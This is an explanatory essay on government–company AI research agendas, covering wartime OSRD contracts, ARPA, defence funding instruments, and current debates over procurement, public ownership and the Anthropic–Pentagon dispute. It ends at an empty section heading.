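# Should governments set long-term AI research agendas with companies, as Cold War defence contracts did?

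## Research contracts and procurement

Under a research contract, a government pays a university or company to work on a problem. The government usually covers the costs, and the contractor does not promise a finished product. In procurement, a government buys a product or service, or access to one, for use. After 1945 the American armed services relied heavily on research contracts to fund years of work by universities and companies on problems the military cared about. Much of modern computing came out of that work.

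Some people now want governments to set long-term AI research agendas with companies, as Cold War defence contracts did. An agenda here is a list of problems to work on over several years, with money and people assigned to them. Others want governments to buy what the market makes, build public laboratories and computers, or keep defence agencies out of research altogether. These proposals differ in what governments and companies would owe each other, and most of the available legal forms derive from arrangements that a few science administrators improvised in 1940.

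### The wartime contract

In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, led a group that persuaded President Roosevelt to create a National Defense Research Committee. Until then, the federal government had funded very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. Earlier plans had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy and the government had to account to taxpayers for the money. At its first meeting, on 2 July 1940, the committee decided to hire universities and companies instead of doing the research itself. In 1941 Roosevelt made it part of a larger body under Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). By mid-1946 OSRD had spent $536 million, nearly $8 billion in 2020 money, on more than 2,500 contracts, according to Gross and Sampat's *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (2020). Ten states received 90%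 of the money, and the radar laboratory at MIT employed over 4,000 people at its peak.

The committee's sections were small groups of civilian specialists, each covering one field, and their ideas included infrared night-vision goggles. A contract for such work would have started when a section, the armed services or an Allied government suggested a problem. The section then drew up a proposal with a plan, possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. The government therefore chose the problem, mostly through scientists in regular contact with officers who knew what was going wrong in the field.

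In medical research, by contrast, laboratories sent in their own proposals, expert committees gave each one a letter grade, and OSRD usually funded the ones the committees recommended.

To find contractors, the committee surveyed universities in the summer of 1940 and compiled a list of their staff and facilities. The committee's sections first sought contractors who could deliver outstanding results fastest, preferably without new buildings or new hires. For devices that might go into production, they avoided districts already short of labour. They also spread the work around where they could, and considered cost last.

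The contract required the contractor to study a stated problem and deliver a final report by a stated date, but it left the method open. Bush called this "giving a man his head". Contractors almost always began work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract.

Under a rule of "no gain, no loss", OSRD repaid what the work cost and added an allowance for overhead, the project's share of costs such as buildings and administration. The allowance began at 50% of labour costs for universities and 100% for companies, so a university that spent $10,000 on wages could bill another $5,000. But when OSRD's accountants reviewed the largest contractors after the war, they found that about half had received too much overhead, a tenth had received too little, and the rest had broken even. According to the historian Roger Geiger, universities were generally slow to see how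 they could benefit from this new source of money.

Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, on the informal understanding that the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) would extend them if the work was going well. This gave OSRD regular chances to end a project.

Patents caused the most trouble. The committee's first clause gave the government sole power to decide who would own any invention and who could use it, on the principle that the public should own what it had paid for. Several companies refused to sign. Gross and Sampat quote the official history's explanation that the government wanted firms to take their best people off their own projects and put them, at cost, on problems close to the firms' regular business. A company could then be barred from using its own invention while a competitor held a licence to it.

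After long negotiations the committee offered a clause later called the "long form". It gave the contractor the first right to patent and the government a permanent, royalty-free licence for military and national defence purposes. The committee had wanted a licence for every government use but failed to get it. Nearly all industrial contractors signed the long form. OSRD kept the older clause, which presumed government ownership and became known as the "short form", for medical research and for the big university laboratories working on radar, rockets and submarine detection. Atomic research began under the long form, and OSRD moved it to the short form once a weapon looked possible.

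The industrial version survives in *Patent Rights* (2014), the standard clause in today's federal research contracts. The clause lets the contractor keep ownership of an invention and gives the government an "irrevocable, paid-up license" to use it anywhere in the world.

Little of OSRD's research was published during the war. In a November 1944 letter that Bush printed with his report *Science, the Endless Frontier*, Roosevelt wrote that OSRD had worked "in the utmost secrecy". Even inside the organisation, divisions shared only the information the work required. Medical research was again less restricted, and its committee circulated non-confidential progress reports among investigators.

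Much of what historians know about wartime research contracts comes from Vannevar Bush and his colleagues, who had policies to promote when they wrote. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, advise reading those accounts with caution. The evidence on the contracts themselves and on total spending is more reliable, because the records survive in the National Archives.

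### The Office of Naval Research and ARPA

OSRD closed after the war, but the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which Congress set up in August 1946, kept using its cost-repaying research contract in peacetime. Academic scientists now usually proposed their own projects, much of the work was basic science, and they could publish most of the results in journals. Until the National Science Foundation opened in 1950, ONR was the main federal sponsor of academic research outside medicine and atomic energy.

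The US Department of Defense created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. ARPA had no laboratories. It relied on programme managers, who chose research problems and teams and could end projects. The Office of Naval Research or another service office often wrote and administered the contracts for ARPA. Work could run for many years, as it did at the computing office that ARPA opened in 1962. The agency became DARPA, with a D for Defense, in 1972.

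Gross and Sampat point out that none of the postwar agencies quite copies OSRD. OSRD worked on problems the military already had, and mostly took basic science as given because there was no time to do more of it. Later civilian agencies, such as the National Science Foundation, mainly fund what investigators propose. ONR and ARPA fall somewhere between, and historians disagree about how far the two agencies steered the work they paid for.

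### How the Pentagon sorts its research

The Pentagon budgets for research and development by how close the work is to equipment that soldiers can use. *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (Sargent, 2022) gives the official definitions of these categories. Three of them matter most here, and people in the field often call them by their budget codes.

- Basic research (6.1) seeks to understand fundamental phenomena, with no particular process or product in mind, in fields that bear on long-term national security.
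- Applied research (6.2) starts from a known military need and looks for ways to meet it. It can go as far as rough laboratory hardware, and stops short of developing a system.
- Advanced technology development (6.3) builds components into prototypes and tries them out, in the field or in simulation. Its result is proof that a technology works. Hardware for service use comes later, under other codes.

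In AI, a study of why neural networks work on data they were not trained on would be basic research. Testing whether a network can pick out vehicles in poor satellite images would be applied research, and flying the resulting system on a drone in an exercise would be advanced technology development.

Together the three make up the Pentagon's "science and technology" budget. It came to $21.5 billion in fiscal 2024, or 15% of the main research and development account, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The other 85% went mostly to developing particular systems, upgrading fielded ones and running test ranges. The science and technology share is small, but it is important to some university departments. The Pentagon supplies 46% of the federal money for academic research in computer and information sciences.

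### The instruments

An agency with money to spend on research has several legal forms to choose from.

A *grant* supports work that serves a public purpose, largely on the researcher's own terms. The agency expects no direct service in return and has little involvement in the work.

Under a *research contract*, the agency pays for effort. The contractor must make an honest attempt at the problem and report on it, and doing so fulfils the contract even if the idea turns out to be wrong. The agency covers allowable costs up to a ceiling and often adds a fee.

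A *procurement contract* pays for a specified product or service, often at a fixed price. American law also treats research contracts as procurement, because the Federal Acquisition Regulation governs both. But a laboratory hired to look for a better radio does not breach its contract by failing to find one, as a supplier would by failing to deliver a specified radio.

An *other transaction agreement* gets its name from a catch-all phrase in the 1958 law that founded NASA. It is exempt from most procurement rules, including the standard patent clause, so the two sides negotiate terms that a normal contract would fix. Congress gave DARPA the power to sign such agreements for research in 1989 and for prototypes in 1993, and later extended both powers across the Pentagon. In research agreements, the other parties should pay at least half the cost where practicable. Prototype agreements pay for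 building and testing a trial version of something the military may want. If the agency held a competition at the start and the prototype succeeds, the agency can sign a production deal without holding another. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI) are prototype agreements.

A *memorandum of understanding* records what two parties intend to do together. It normally commits no money, and a court will rarely enforce it.

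On five practical questions, the usual terms compare as follows.

| Instrument | Who chooses the problem? | Effort or product? | Who owns the result? | Who may publish it or restrict its use? | What happens on failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The researcher, within a field the agency names | Effort | The researcher's institution; the government has a licence | The researcher publishes freely; the agency has little say | The money is gone; the agency may not fund the next proposal |
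| Research contract | The agency, often after hearing proposals | Effort | Usually the contractor; the government has a licence | The contractor publishes basic work; the agency can review or classify the rest | The government still pays the costs, and can stop or decline to renew |
| Procurement contract | The agency, by writing a specification or choosing from what is on sale | Product or service | The government owns goods it buys; the seller usually keeps the design and licenses the software | The seller's licence may limit use, unless the agency bargains for more | The seller must put it right or risk losing the contract and paying damages |
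| Other transaction, research | Agency and company together | Effort, often at shared cost | Negotiable | Negotiable | Each side loses what it put in |
| Other transaction, prototype | The agency names a need; the company proposes an answer | A prototype, often with payment by milestone | Negotiable | Negotiable | Payments can stop at a missed milestone, and no production deal follows |
| Memorandum of understanding | Both parties | Neither | Each party keeps its own | Whatever the parties agree, with little legal force | Either party walks away |

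These distinctions are less clear in actual agreements. An agency can put so many milestones in a research contract that it works much like a purchase, and "negotiable" terms can range from full government ownership to an ordinary commercial licence.

### Who pays for American research

When ARPA was young, most American research money came from the federal government. In records going back to 1953, federal spending on research and development peaked relative to the economy in 1964. That year the government paid for 67% of all US research and development and business for 31%, according to *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), from the National Science Foundation's statistical centre, NCSES. Business has been the larger funder since 1980. In 2024, the latest year available, it paid for 75% of an estimated $993 billion and the federal government for 19%, according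 to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026).

Most of that money goes on development, which companies dominate. The shift is milder for research alone. The federal share of research funding peaked at 63% in the mid-1960s. Business funded half by 2022, according to NCSES's *Business Sector Funded Half of U.S. Research Performance in 2022* (2025). The government is still the largest funder of basic research, with 40% in 2024 against 34% for business.

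Federal spending on research and development rose from $78 billion in 1964 to $148 billion in 2024, in 2017 dollars, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, but business spending grew much faster. The part of the federal money that goes to companies shrank. In 1964 companies carried out about 57% of federally funded research and development, worth some $45 billion in 2017 dollars. By 2024 they carried out 19%, worth $28 billion, which was less than either universities or the government's own laboratories.

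Defence's share of federal research and development funding has also fallen, from about 85% in the Sputnik years to roughly half today. War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026) attributes this more to the growth of civilian research, especially biomedical research, than to any reduction in Pentagon funding.

American businesses carried out $65 billion of AI research and development in 2023, according to the National Science Board. That was about three times the Pentagon's fiscal 2024 science and technology budget for all fields.

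## The case for a research agenda set by government with companies

Advocates of a joint research agenda worry that companies, which now pay for most AI research, leave out work that a country may need but no customer has asked for. The fullest American version of the proposal came in 2021 from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018 and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired. A think tank, two executives of a defence software company and two former White House officials proposed later versions.

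People often cite these authors together, but the authors ask for different things. Some want more public money for research, some want a shared national purpose so that engineers and companies choose to work on what the country needs, and some want an agreed list of problems. A government could meet either of the first two demands without setting a research agenda. It could double its research budget and let scientists pick every topic, or it could persuade engineers to join military projects that nobody had planned more than a year ahead.

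### Who asks for what

In *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) complained that the federal government championed AI in speeches but spent little on it. The commission wanted a White House council, chaired by the vice president, to write a national technology strategy. It called for "a government-led process" to sustain a research agenda that served national needs, but rejected a state-directed economy, a five-year plan and "military-civil fusion", China's policy of tying civilian technology companies to its armed forces.

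NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation*, a chapter of detailed instructions for Congress and the White House, proposes raising federal spending on non-defence AI research and development from about $1 billion in fiscal 2020 to $32 billion by fiscal 2026. A new National Technology Foundation would fund work on eight technologies, with a budget growing to $20 billion a year. One of its units would copy DARPA, including its use of programme managers. The chapter also names 11 areas of AI research that matter to the country and "may not receive significant private-sector investment". They include testing AI systems throughout their working lives, keeping them reliable under attack, predicting how groups of them interact, protecting personal data and measuring risk.

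Companies would be partners and bidders. A board appointed by the president would keep the foundation's research areas up to date. The commission also proposed awarding some of the money without tying it to those areas, through five-year awards of about $5.5 million each for researchers to follow their own ideas "without prescribed outcomes".

Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, to carry on the commission's work. In a January 2024 white paper, SCSP (2024) mainly asked for money. It repeated the $32 billion target and wanted all federal research and development to reach 1% of GDP by 2030. It argued that private research should stay focused on products and short timetables, while the government should supply "patient capital" that lasted several years and survived changes of administration. SCSP named few AI problems, though testing frontier models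 was one. Some of its proposed reforms would loosen control over topics, including a research lottery and a "golden ticket" that would let one reviewer fund a project the others had turned down.

In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, and his deputy Nicholas Zamiska argue that the engineers of the Second World War and the Cold War took on great public projects because they shared a national culture. In their view, universities later stopped teaching that culture, and talent drifted into advertising and takeaway apps. Their main demand is for shared purpose, according to Kainoa Lowman's review in Washington Monthly. They also suggest a "Manhattan Project" for battlefield AI and a larger share of the defence budget for AI, but do not develop either idea.

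Lowman finds no evidence in the book that graduates chose Facebook over public service because they lacked patriotism, and he says pay might explain the choice. He also notes that Palantir would gain from the bigger AI budget. A critic in Common Dreams writes that Karp and his co-founder Peter Thiel "clearly feel that what's good for Palantir is good for America".

The companies' commercial interest does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask what they want the government to pay for. *The War Over Defense Tech*, by the historian Susannah Glickman (2025), describes a movement of newer defence firms that want to take guaranteed contracts away from the older ones and have the armed services bid against each other. She quotes a private-equity manager telling a defence summit that "if you want daily software upgrades, you gotta pay software margins". The manager was describing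 procurement at a software company's profits, and a research contract that only repaid costs would suit these firms much less.

Glickman's larger complaint is that Palantir and its allies praise Cold War industrial policy while backing an administration that is dismantling what remains of it. She attributes the old defence industry to government planning and money, not to the heroic founders they credit. Her account weakens the firms' claim that they should lead a revival, but it helps the case for a public agenda because it implies that the state was once able to plan.

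The remaining proposal includes no new research budget. In *The AI Grand Bargain*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Buchanan and Collins (2025), who both worked on technology in the Biden White House, call it "wonderful for taxpayers" that private capital has been enough to advance AI. They want the government to help companies get electricity, foreign talent and protection from spies. In return, companies would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt AI. The proposal frames shared purpose as an exchange and lists uses for AI, such as cyber-operations, logistics and weapons design, whereas NSCAI listed research problems. The closest it comes to joint research is safety testing, on which Buchanan and Collins want companies and officials to spend more time and money. They cite work by two government departments and Anthropic to check whether models contain dangerous knowledge about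 nuclear weapons. Buchanan discloses that he advises Anthropic, which would benefit from the government's side of the bargain.

### The argument in four premises

Taken together, these authors and the commentators on this year's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon supply a stronger argument than any one of them makes alone:

1. Companies neglect research that is slow or unprofitable, such as how to keep AI reliable under attack.
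2. Defence agencies once paid for research of that kind, and could do so again.
3. If government and companies agree an agenda early, they settle purposes and limits before there is a product to fight over.
4. Rival states direct their own research, so a country that leaves everything to the market may fall behind.

If all four hold, the government has a reason to work with companies to draw up a list of research problems, and to pay for years of work on them.

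### Work that companies leave undone

An attacker can make an AI system fail by making small changes to its input. A few stickers on a road sign, for instance, can make an image classifier mislabel the sign. Defences take years to develop, and a buyer cannot easily tell whether a seller has built good ones.

Companies have some reason to work on this, because a bank will not buy a model that a stranger can trick into moving money. So the first premise can only mean that companies do less about the problem than the public needs, and there are good grounds for thinking so. A company that finds a better defence may keep it secret, and then a hospital that uses another company's model gets no benefit. If the company publishes, the hospital benefits without paying, which economists call a spillover. Either way, the company earns less than the research is worth to everyone. The gap is wider for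 military uses, since few commercial customers need a vision system that works through smoke while an enemy tries to blind it.

The government must also be able to tell which problems companies will neglect, and NSCAI's record on this is mixed. Its 11 areas included systems that pursue goals with little supervision, and progress "toward more general AI". Frontier AI companies have since made both their main business. In late 2025, Buchanan and Collins wrote that capital markets were funding AI on a scale that would once have required government money. An agency that funded the whole 2021 list would have spent part of its budget in fields where companies were about to spend many times more. Testing, reliability under attack and risk measurement look like better choices, because much of their benefit goes to people other than the company that pays for them.

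Setting a good research agenda takes expertise, and Buchanan and Collins say that the government knows "worryingly little" about a technology it is not inventing. They add that many of the AI specialists hired under Biden have since left or been fired. NSCAI's plan for independent programme managers would help only if the government could hire people as good as those the companies employ.

### Whether the old sponsors would pay

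Defence agencies paid for long-term research that promised no product, including work behind the ARPANET. How much they steered that research is disputed. For the second premise to hold today, the agencies must still want such work, and companies must be willing to do it on the terms offered.

The Pentagon's closure of the Office of Net Assessment, its in-house think tank on long-term strategy, in March 2025 is one bad sign about the agencies. According to Washington Technology's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026), a spokesperson tied the closure to cuts in basic research that was not immediately applicable to weapons. The department brought back a smaller version that October. The office ran no laboratories, so its closure is weak evidence about the Pentagon's research budget as a whole. The stated reason is more worrying, because an agenda of slow problems would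 consist largely of work with no immediate use in weapons.

The Energy Department might be a better sponsor. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) points out that the department and its predecessors have protected nuclear secrets for nearly 80 years and that its laboratories have some of the world's fastest computers. He thinks the laboratories could support several companies' AI projects at once while protecting each company's intellectual property. That would address the fear that kept several companies from signing the first wartime contracts.

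Price may be the harder problem, because wartime contracts only covered costs and investors in frontier AI companies expect far more. The Takshashila Institution's *Sooner or Later, Anthropic is Likely to Fall in Line* (2026) describes how bargaining power has changed: the Cold War state produced innovations and passed them to the private sector, whereas leading private laboratories now try to set the terms on which the military uses theirs. Buchanan and Collins also expect executives who have done well on their own to be reluctant.

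Buchanan and Collins propose a bargain in which companies help the military adopt AI in return for government help. Companies want grid connections, visas for researchers and warnings about foreign hackers, and only the government can provide some of these. A government could also ask for research on an agreed list of topics, offering this help as an alternative to funding, though Buchanan and Collins do not propose it.

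According to *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, several agencies and companies already see a need for multiyear, government-backed contracts for leading AI companies, tied to spending on infrastructure. A multiyear contract need not pay for research, however. It could instead commit the government to buying access to a model for five years.

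### Settling limits before there is a product

Recent events have strengthened the third premise most. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its dispute with the Pentagon became public. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic dispute proves sovereign AI is next economic battleground* (2026) argues that the two sides should have settled the disputed terms before they signed a first contract.

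If a government and a company agree on terms before a system exists, either can walk away with little loss, because no military unit depends on the system yet and no company counts on the revenue. For example, a contract for research on summarising intelligence reports could rule out, from the first day, any use of the results in choosing targets.

A joint research agenda works only if both sides can foresee how the results will be used. They often could with radar, but the uses of a general AI model are harder to foresee, because the same system that summarises reports can also write software or search private messages. An agreement about the research problem will not cover everything the results make possible.

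The terms must also hold once the research succeeds. The wartime switch of atomic research to a stricter patent clause is a discouraging precedent. Today, a company that wants to limit how the government uses its inventions has to negotiate an exception to the standard licence, perhaps through an other transaction agreement. Buchanan and Collins, who favour closer ties, expect "constant renegotiation". A joint agenda could help by giving the two sides a regular place to renegotiate, but it would not settle the terms in advance.

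Most of the remedies commentators proposed for the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon were not research contracts. Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, asks whether the executive, companies or Congress should set the limits on military AI, and wants Congress involved. A Lawfare essay also says Congress should write the rules. Its author accepts that Anthropic may choose its customers, but compares the company's conditions to Lockheed Martin selling the military a fighter jet and then deciding which missions the jet may fly. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, call for new laws against military uses that the public finds unacceptable, and for stronger legal protection for companies in procurement.

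These writers have a good point against relying on contracts. A limit agreed between one agency and one company binds only those two, and the agency can look for another supplier, whereas a law binds every agency whichever supplier it uses. Research contracts could still set technical details that a statute cannot, such as how reliable a system must be before anyone uses it near civilians.

An opinion piece on Fox News instead argues that the government must own its core military algorithms outright. Government ownership would end disputes over terms of use by removing the company's say. It would also be much closer to state direction than anything NSCAI recommended.

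### Rivals that direct their research

All of these proposals cite competition with China. NSCAI warned in 2021 that China had a reasonable chance of overtaking the United States as the leading centre of AI innovation within a decade. Karp and Zamiska worry about Chinese drone swarms. SCSP says the Chinese Communist Party names priority technologies and then directs several sources of investment to them, including a $40 billion semiconductor fund launched in 2023. SCSP puts China's total R&D spending at about $421 billion in 2022, up more than 10% from 2021.

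These figures show that China spends heavily and with a plan. The fourth premise supports a research agenda only if that planning is what makes China strong and its advantage lies in research. Buchanan and Collins instead point to China's electricity production, which is more than twice America's, and to the close ties between its AI companies and its security services. They see its great weakness as its inability to make advanced chips in large quantities, although Beijing has made chips a priority. American companies still led almost every assessment of general AI capability in late 2025, after a decade in which the government mostly left them alone. The comparison with China therefore supports building power stations and speeding up military adoption of AI more clearly than it supports a list of research problems.

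The rivalry also explains why so many people call for another Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026) collects official examples in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". An essay in *The National Interest* (2025) claims that China is the country actually applying the project's lessons.

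Gibbons thinks such nuclear comparisons are misdirecting policy. She grants that they draw attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president or the head of an AI company. But a nuclear weapon does harm directly when a leader launches it, whereas a released AI model may do harm later and at scale, through many users its makers do not control. A separate Lawfare essay makes the related objection that advanced AI will be useful across many fields, like other general-purpose technologies, and that its mere existence will not give one country a decisive advantage as a "wonder weapon" might.

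The government's position has also changed. In the 1940s it owned the atomic bomb project and hired companies to help. An article in the South China Morning Post argues that Washington is a "mere tenant" under the Genesis Mission, which combines the resources of the Energy Department and technology companies. An essay for the Federation of American Scientists argues that people who want a new bomb project tend to forget that secrecy was the overriding feature of the original. Secrecy would be unsuitable for research on reliability under attack, because hospitals and banks benefit only if they can learn of the results.

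The historian Adam Tooze argues more generally, in *Against historic normalization* (2026), that people reach for historical comparisons in uncertain times because the stories they choose have reassuring endings. The Manhattan Project fits that pattern for its American admirers, since it produced a working bomb and their side won the war.

These criticisms are strong objections to Karp's "Manhattan Project" and the official slogans, but they apply much less to NSCAI's plan, which involved many problems, several agencies and no single secret device. Buchanan and Collins also reject the nuclear model. They prefer the American railways of the 1800s, where private companies did most of the planning and building while the government organised permits and set rules for track gauges, air brakes and couplings. But that precedent concerns standards and permits, and it offers little guidance on how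 a government and a company should choose research problems together.

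## The cases for buying from the market and for building public capacity

To run a joint research agenda, officials have to choose good problems, fund the work steadily for years, and deal competently with companies that know more about AI than they do. Some critics think the American government is bad at all of this and should buy what companies already make. Others think it lost these skills by buying for fifty years instead of building, and they want it to own more of the technology. The two groups draw opposite conclusions from much the same history of defence contracting.

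### Buying what companies build

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, made the commercial argument in his October 2024 essay "The Defense Reformation", which he presented to senators three months later (Sankar 2025, *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*). He attributes most of the Pentagon's troubles to its position as the only buyer, which economists call a monopsony. Missile makers have hardly anyone else to sell to, so if the Pentagon misjudges what kind of missile it needs, they build the wrong one. Phone buyers, by contrast, can switch to another phone when a company misjudges what they want. Firms with better prospects elsewhere leave the defence market, and Sankar thinks the firms that stay come to resemble the Pentagon as they learn to please it.

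Sankar would make parts of the government compete as buyers. Two programmes with overlapping jobs would each have a reason to adopt whatever worked before the other did. He would also move perhaps 5% of the budget to the combatant commands, which run military operations, so that the armed services had to win their business. He cites as a precedent the race between the Army, Navy and Air Force to build the first intercontinental missiles.

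He also wants to end most cost-plus contracts, which repay a company's costs and add a fee. Research contracts often work this way. Suppose a company finds a way to do a $10 million job for $6 million. Under a fixed-price contract for $10 million, it would keep the difference. Under a cost-plus contract, the government would repay it less, so the company has little reason to look for the saving.

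Sankar's best example is SpaceX. He says it spent $400 million developing a rocket that NASA had expected to cost $4 billion, and that it cut launch costs by 85%. But the government was involved while SpaceX was developing the rocket. Greenwalt (2025), in *Partnering with Dynamic Tech Can Return the Pentagon to its Warfighting Roots*, mentions that the government used other transaction agreements with SpaceX to regain access to space after the Space Shuttle retired. The case is good evidence against cost-plus contracts, but much weaker evidence that a government should wait for the market to produce what it needs.

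Bill Greenwalt, a former deputy under secretary of defence, argues in an essay published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that the Pentagon develops weapons much more slowly than it once did. In the 1950s, he writes, it took less than a year to start a weapons programme and get it under contract, and about four years to field something new. Now the first step takes close to nine years and the whole process 10 to 20. He credits the earlier speed to deadlines, to several teams trying different approaches at once, and to money that officials could move from a failing project to a promising one. Venture capital works in a similar way today. A fund expects most of its companies to fail and needs the few survivors to return about ten times the investment. Greenwalt wants the Pentagon to scrap most of its budgeting and contracting rules and work with the companies these funds back.

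Most of this concerns weapons, but Sankar also writes about research. He says Google achieved the breakthrough in large language models by trying to improve its translation service by 3%, "not by blue sky thinking disconnected from reality". Google's translation research did produce the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but it built on decades of work on neural networks, much of it done in universities when the method had few commercial uses. Sankar also objects to contractors choosing their own research projects and billing the government for them. He writes that, because "the 1960s are gone", companies should risk their own money.

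Two former Pentagon officials, Radha Iyengar Plumb and Michael Horowitz, make a different version of the commercial case. They think the Pentagon falls short in using AI, not in researching it. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which Plumb used to run, into its research and engineering arm. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) object that the move would signal to the armed forces that AI was still an experiment, when existing tools could already draft a contract in hours instead of weeks. They write that "the real U.S.-China AI race is about adoption".

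Their main evidence is a programme to give military operations centres a shared, AI-assisted picture of events. It had a basic working version after 18 months and went into worldwide use six months later, which is fast by Pentagon standards. But Plumb's old office led the work, and officers worked with engineers to decide what to build, so the programme also shows how much skill a government needs to adopt anything quickly.

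Expertise is also the commercial side's best reason to doubt a government-led research project. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts what part the American government would play in building an AI system that could do ten years of machine-learning research in one. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, described the exercise in the Washington Examiner article *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). The participants saw advantages in government leadership, including better coordination and security, but they doubted that officials could manage such a project on the Cold War model, because the people with the expertise work at a handful of companies. They thought the government could help most by protecting those companies from foreign spies.

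Laye says the exercise "confirmed" that a new Manhattan Project was not feasible, but the opinions of eleven people can't confirm that. He still wants the government to take an active role, and his proposal is close to a joint agenda. In a partnership like the one that sped up COVID-19 vaccines, officials would set goals and tests, fund a few ambitious projects and coordinate computing power.

Some would extend commercial buying to computing infrastructure. The defence establishment has traditionally insisted on custom data centres that only the government uses. A piece from CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that defence and intelligence work will need far more computing than the government could ever supply, and that the government should use commercial infrastructure as it already uses commercial models.

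Several of these authors would gain if governments took their advice. Palantir calls itself the first software prime contractor, according to Defense One's *Eighteen ways Palantir wants the Pentagon to change* (2024). Sankar's thirteenth thesis would stop the Pentagon, and the non-profit research centres it funds, from building things that companies already sell, which would remove some of Palantir's competition. Andreessen Horowitz is investing more than $1 billion in defence technology, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*.

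### Owning data, models or companies

Advocates of public capacity begin with the control the Pentagon has lost by buying AI. According to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), the military mostly rents its AI and so has little control over the models and data used in life-and-death decisions. People who want the government to own more of the technology can mean three very different things.

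The most modest proposal is for governments to own their data and employ people who understand it. Toh and Mullins give the example of the Maven Smart System, targeting software that taxpayers' money helped to develop but Palantir owns. It holds data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web. To change supplier, a military unit needs that data in a form that another company's software can read. Glickman quotes a former Army officer who used Palantir's software in the 2010s and says the company would recode incoming data "so you couldn't export it again". This is one man's recollection of an older product, but it shows how a customer can have full legal rights to its data and still be unable to switch suppliers.

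Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain its data systems, accepting the initial cost and inefficiency, but still buy commercial technology where it saves money. They want the government to have staff as well as records because of what happened in earlier outsourcing. Mullins (2025), in *The Myths of the Last Supper*, describes the case of Fort Eustis, an Army base in Virginia. In 1982 a contractor won the work of supplying and maintaining the base by bidding $13.9 million less than the estimate for government employees, but its services ended up costing $600,000 more than the employees would have. By the time the contract ran out, the employees had left, so the Army could not take the work back.

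Governments could go further and own models. In *A retired general's warning*, Robert Dees (2026), a retired US Army major general, argues that companies which control the training and terms of use of AI models have an "effective veto power" over how the country uses them. He wants models that the United States and its closest allies can inspect, alter and run without anyone's permission. The government could lead the development itself, work with research institutions, or commission open-weight models, whose trained parameters others can download and run on their own computers.

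A military that held a model's parameters could keep using the model after a quarrel with the developer and test it as hard as it liked, but it would still need someone to train the next one. Dees's proposal also contains a tension. If anyone can download a defence model, China can too, but if only allies can, the model loses much of the outside scrutiny that makes open software attractive. Private companies build the US Navy's ships, although Dees supports his case by saying "we build our own ships". Mullins writes that Congress ordered the Navy in 1967 to have all its new ships built in private yards, and she treats the decision as a mistake.

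In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the state should confiscate the AI companies without compensating their owners, using the Defense Production Act of 1950. He calls this a matter of sovereignty because a few rich men, whom he considers untrustworthy, control a technology that their own researchers say might kill everyone.

That law lets the president make companies fill defence orders first and gives him other powers over industry, but it may not let him seize a company. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier essay in Ackerman's newsletter Forever Wars, explains why. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over the steel mills, and the next year Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse. Ackerman therefore suggested waiting until the AI companies needed a rescue. The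 government could then set contract prices so low that they came close to confiscation, or put the companies into receivership. The plan works only if the companies run out of money, and Ackerman admitted that it had little political support and that outright nationalisation might be impossible under the Act.

Partial ownership has more support. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of each large AI company, according to the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports that President Trump told reporters in June 2026 that the public could become partners in the AI companies, which he thought would be "a beautiful thing". By November 2026, the federal government held shares in 40 companies. Klaassen (2026), in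 *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, calls those stakes bids for control with no exit strategy, unlike past bailouts. The Pentagon has never stated a legal basis for the shares it has taken in its own suppliers, according to Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes*.

Shares in AI companies would give the public part of the profits, and a large enough stake would let the government choose directors. But shares alone would not give the Pentagon a usable copy of its targeting data or a model it could run without the company. A government can ask for both in a contract at far less cost. Even if it owned half of every large AI company, it would still have to decide what research the companies should do, which is the same problem that advocates of a joint agenda face.

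### The Last Supper

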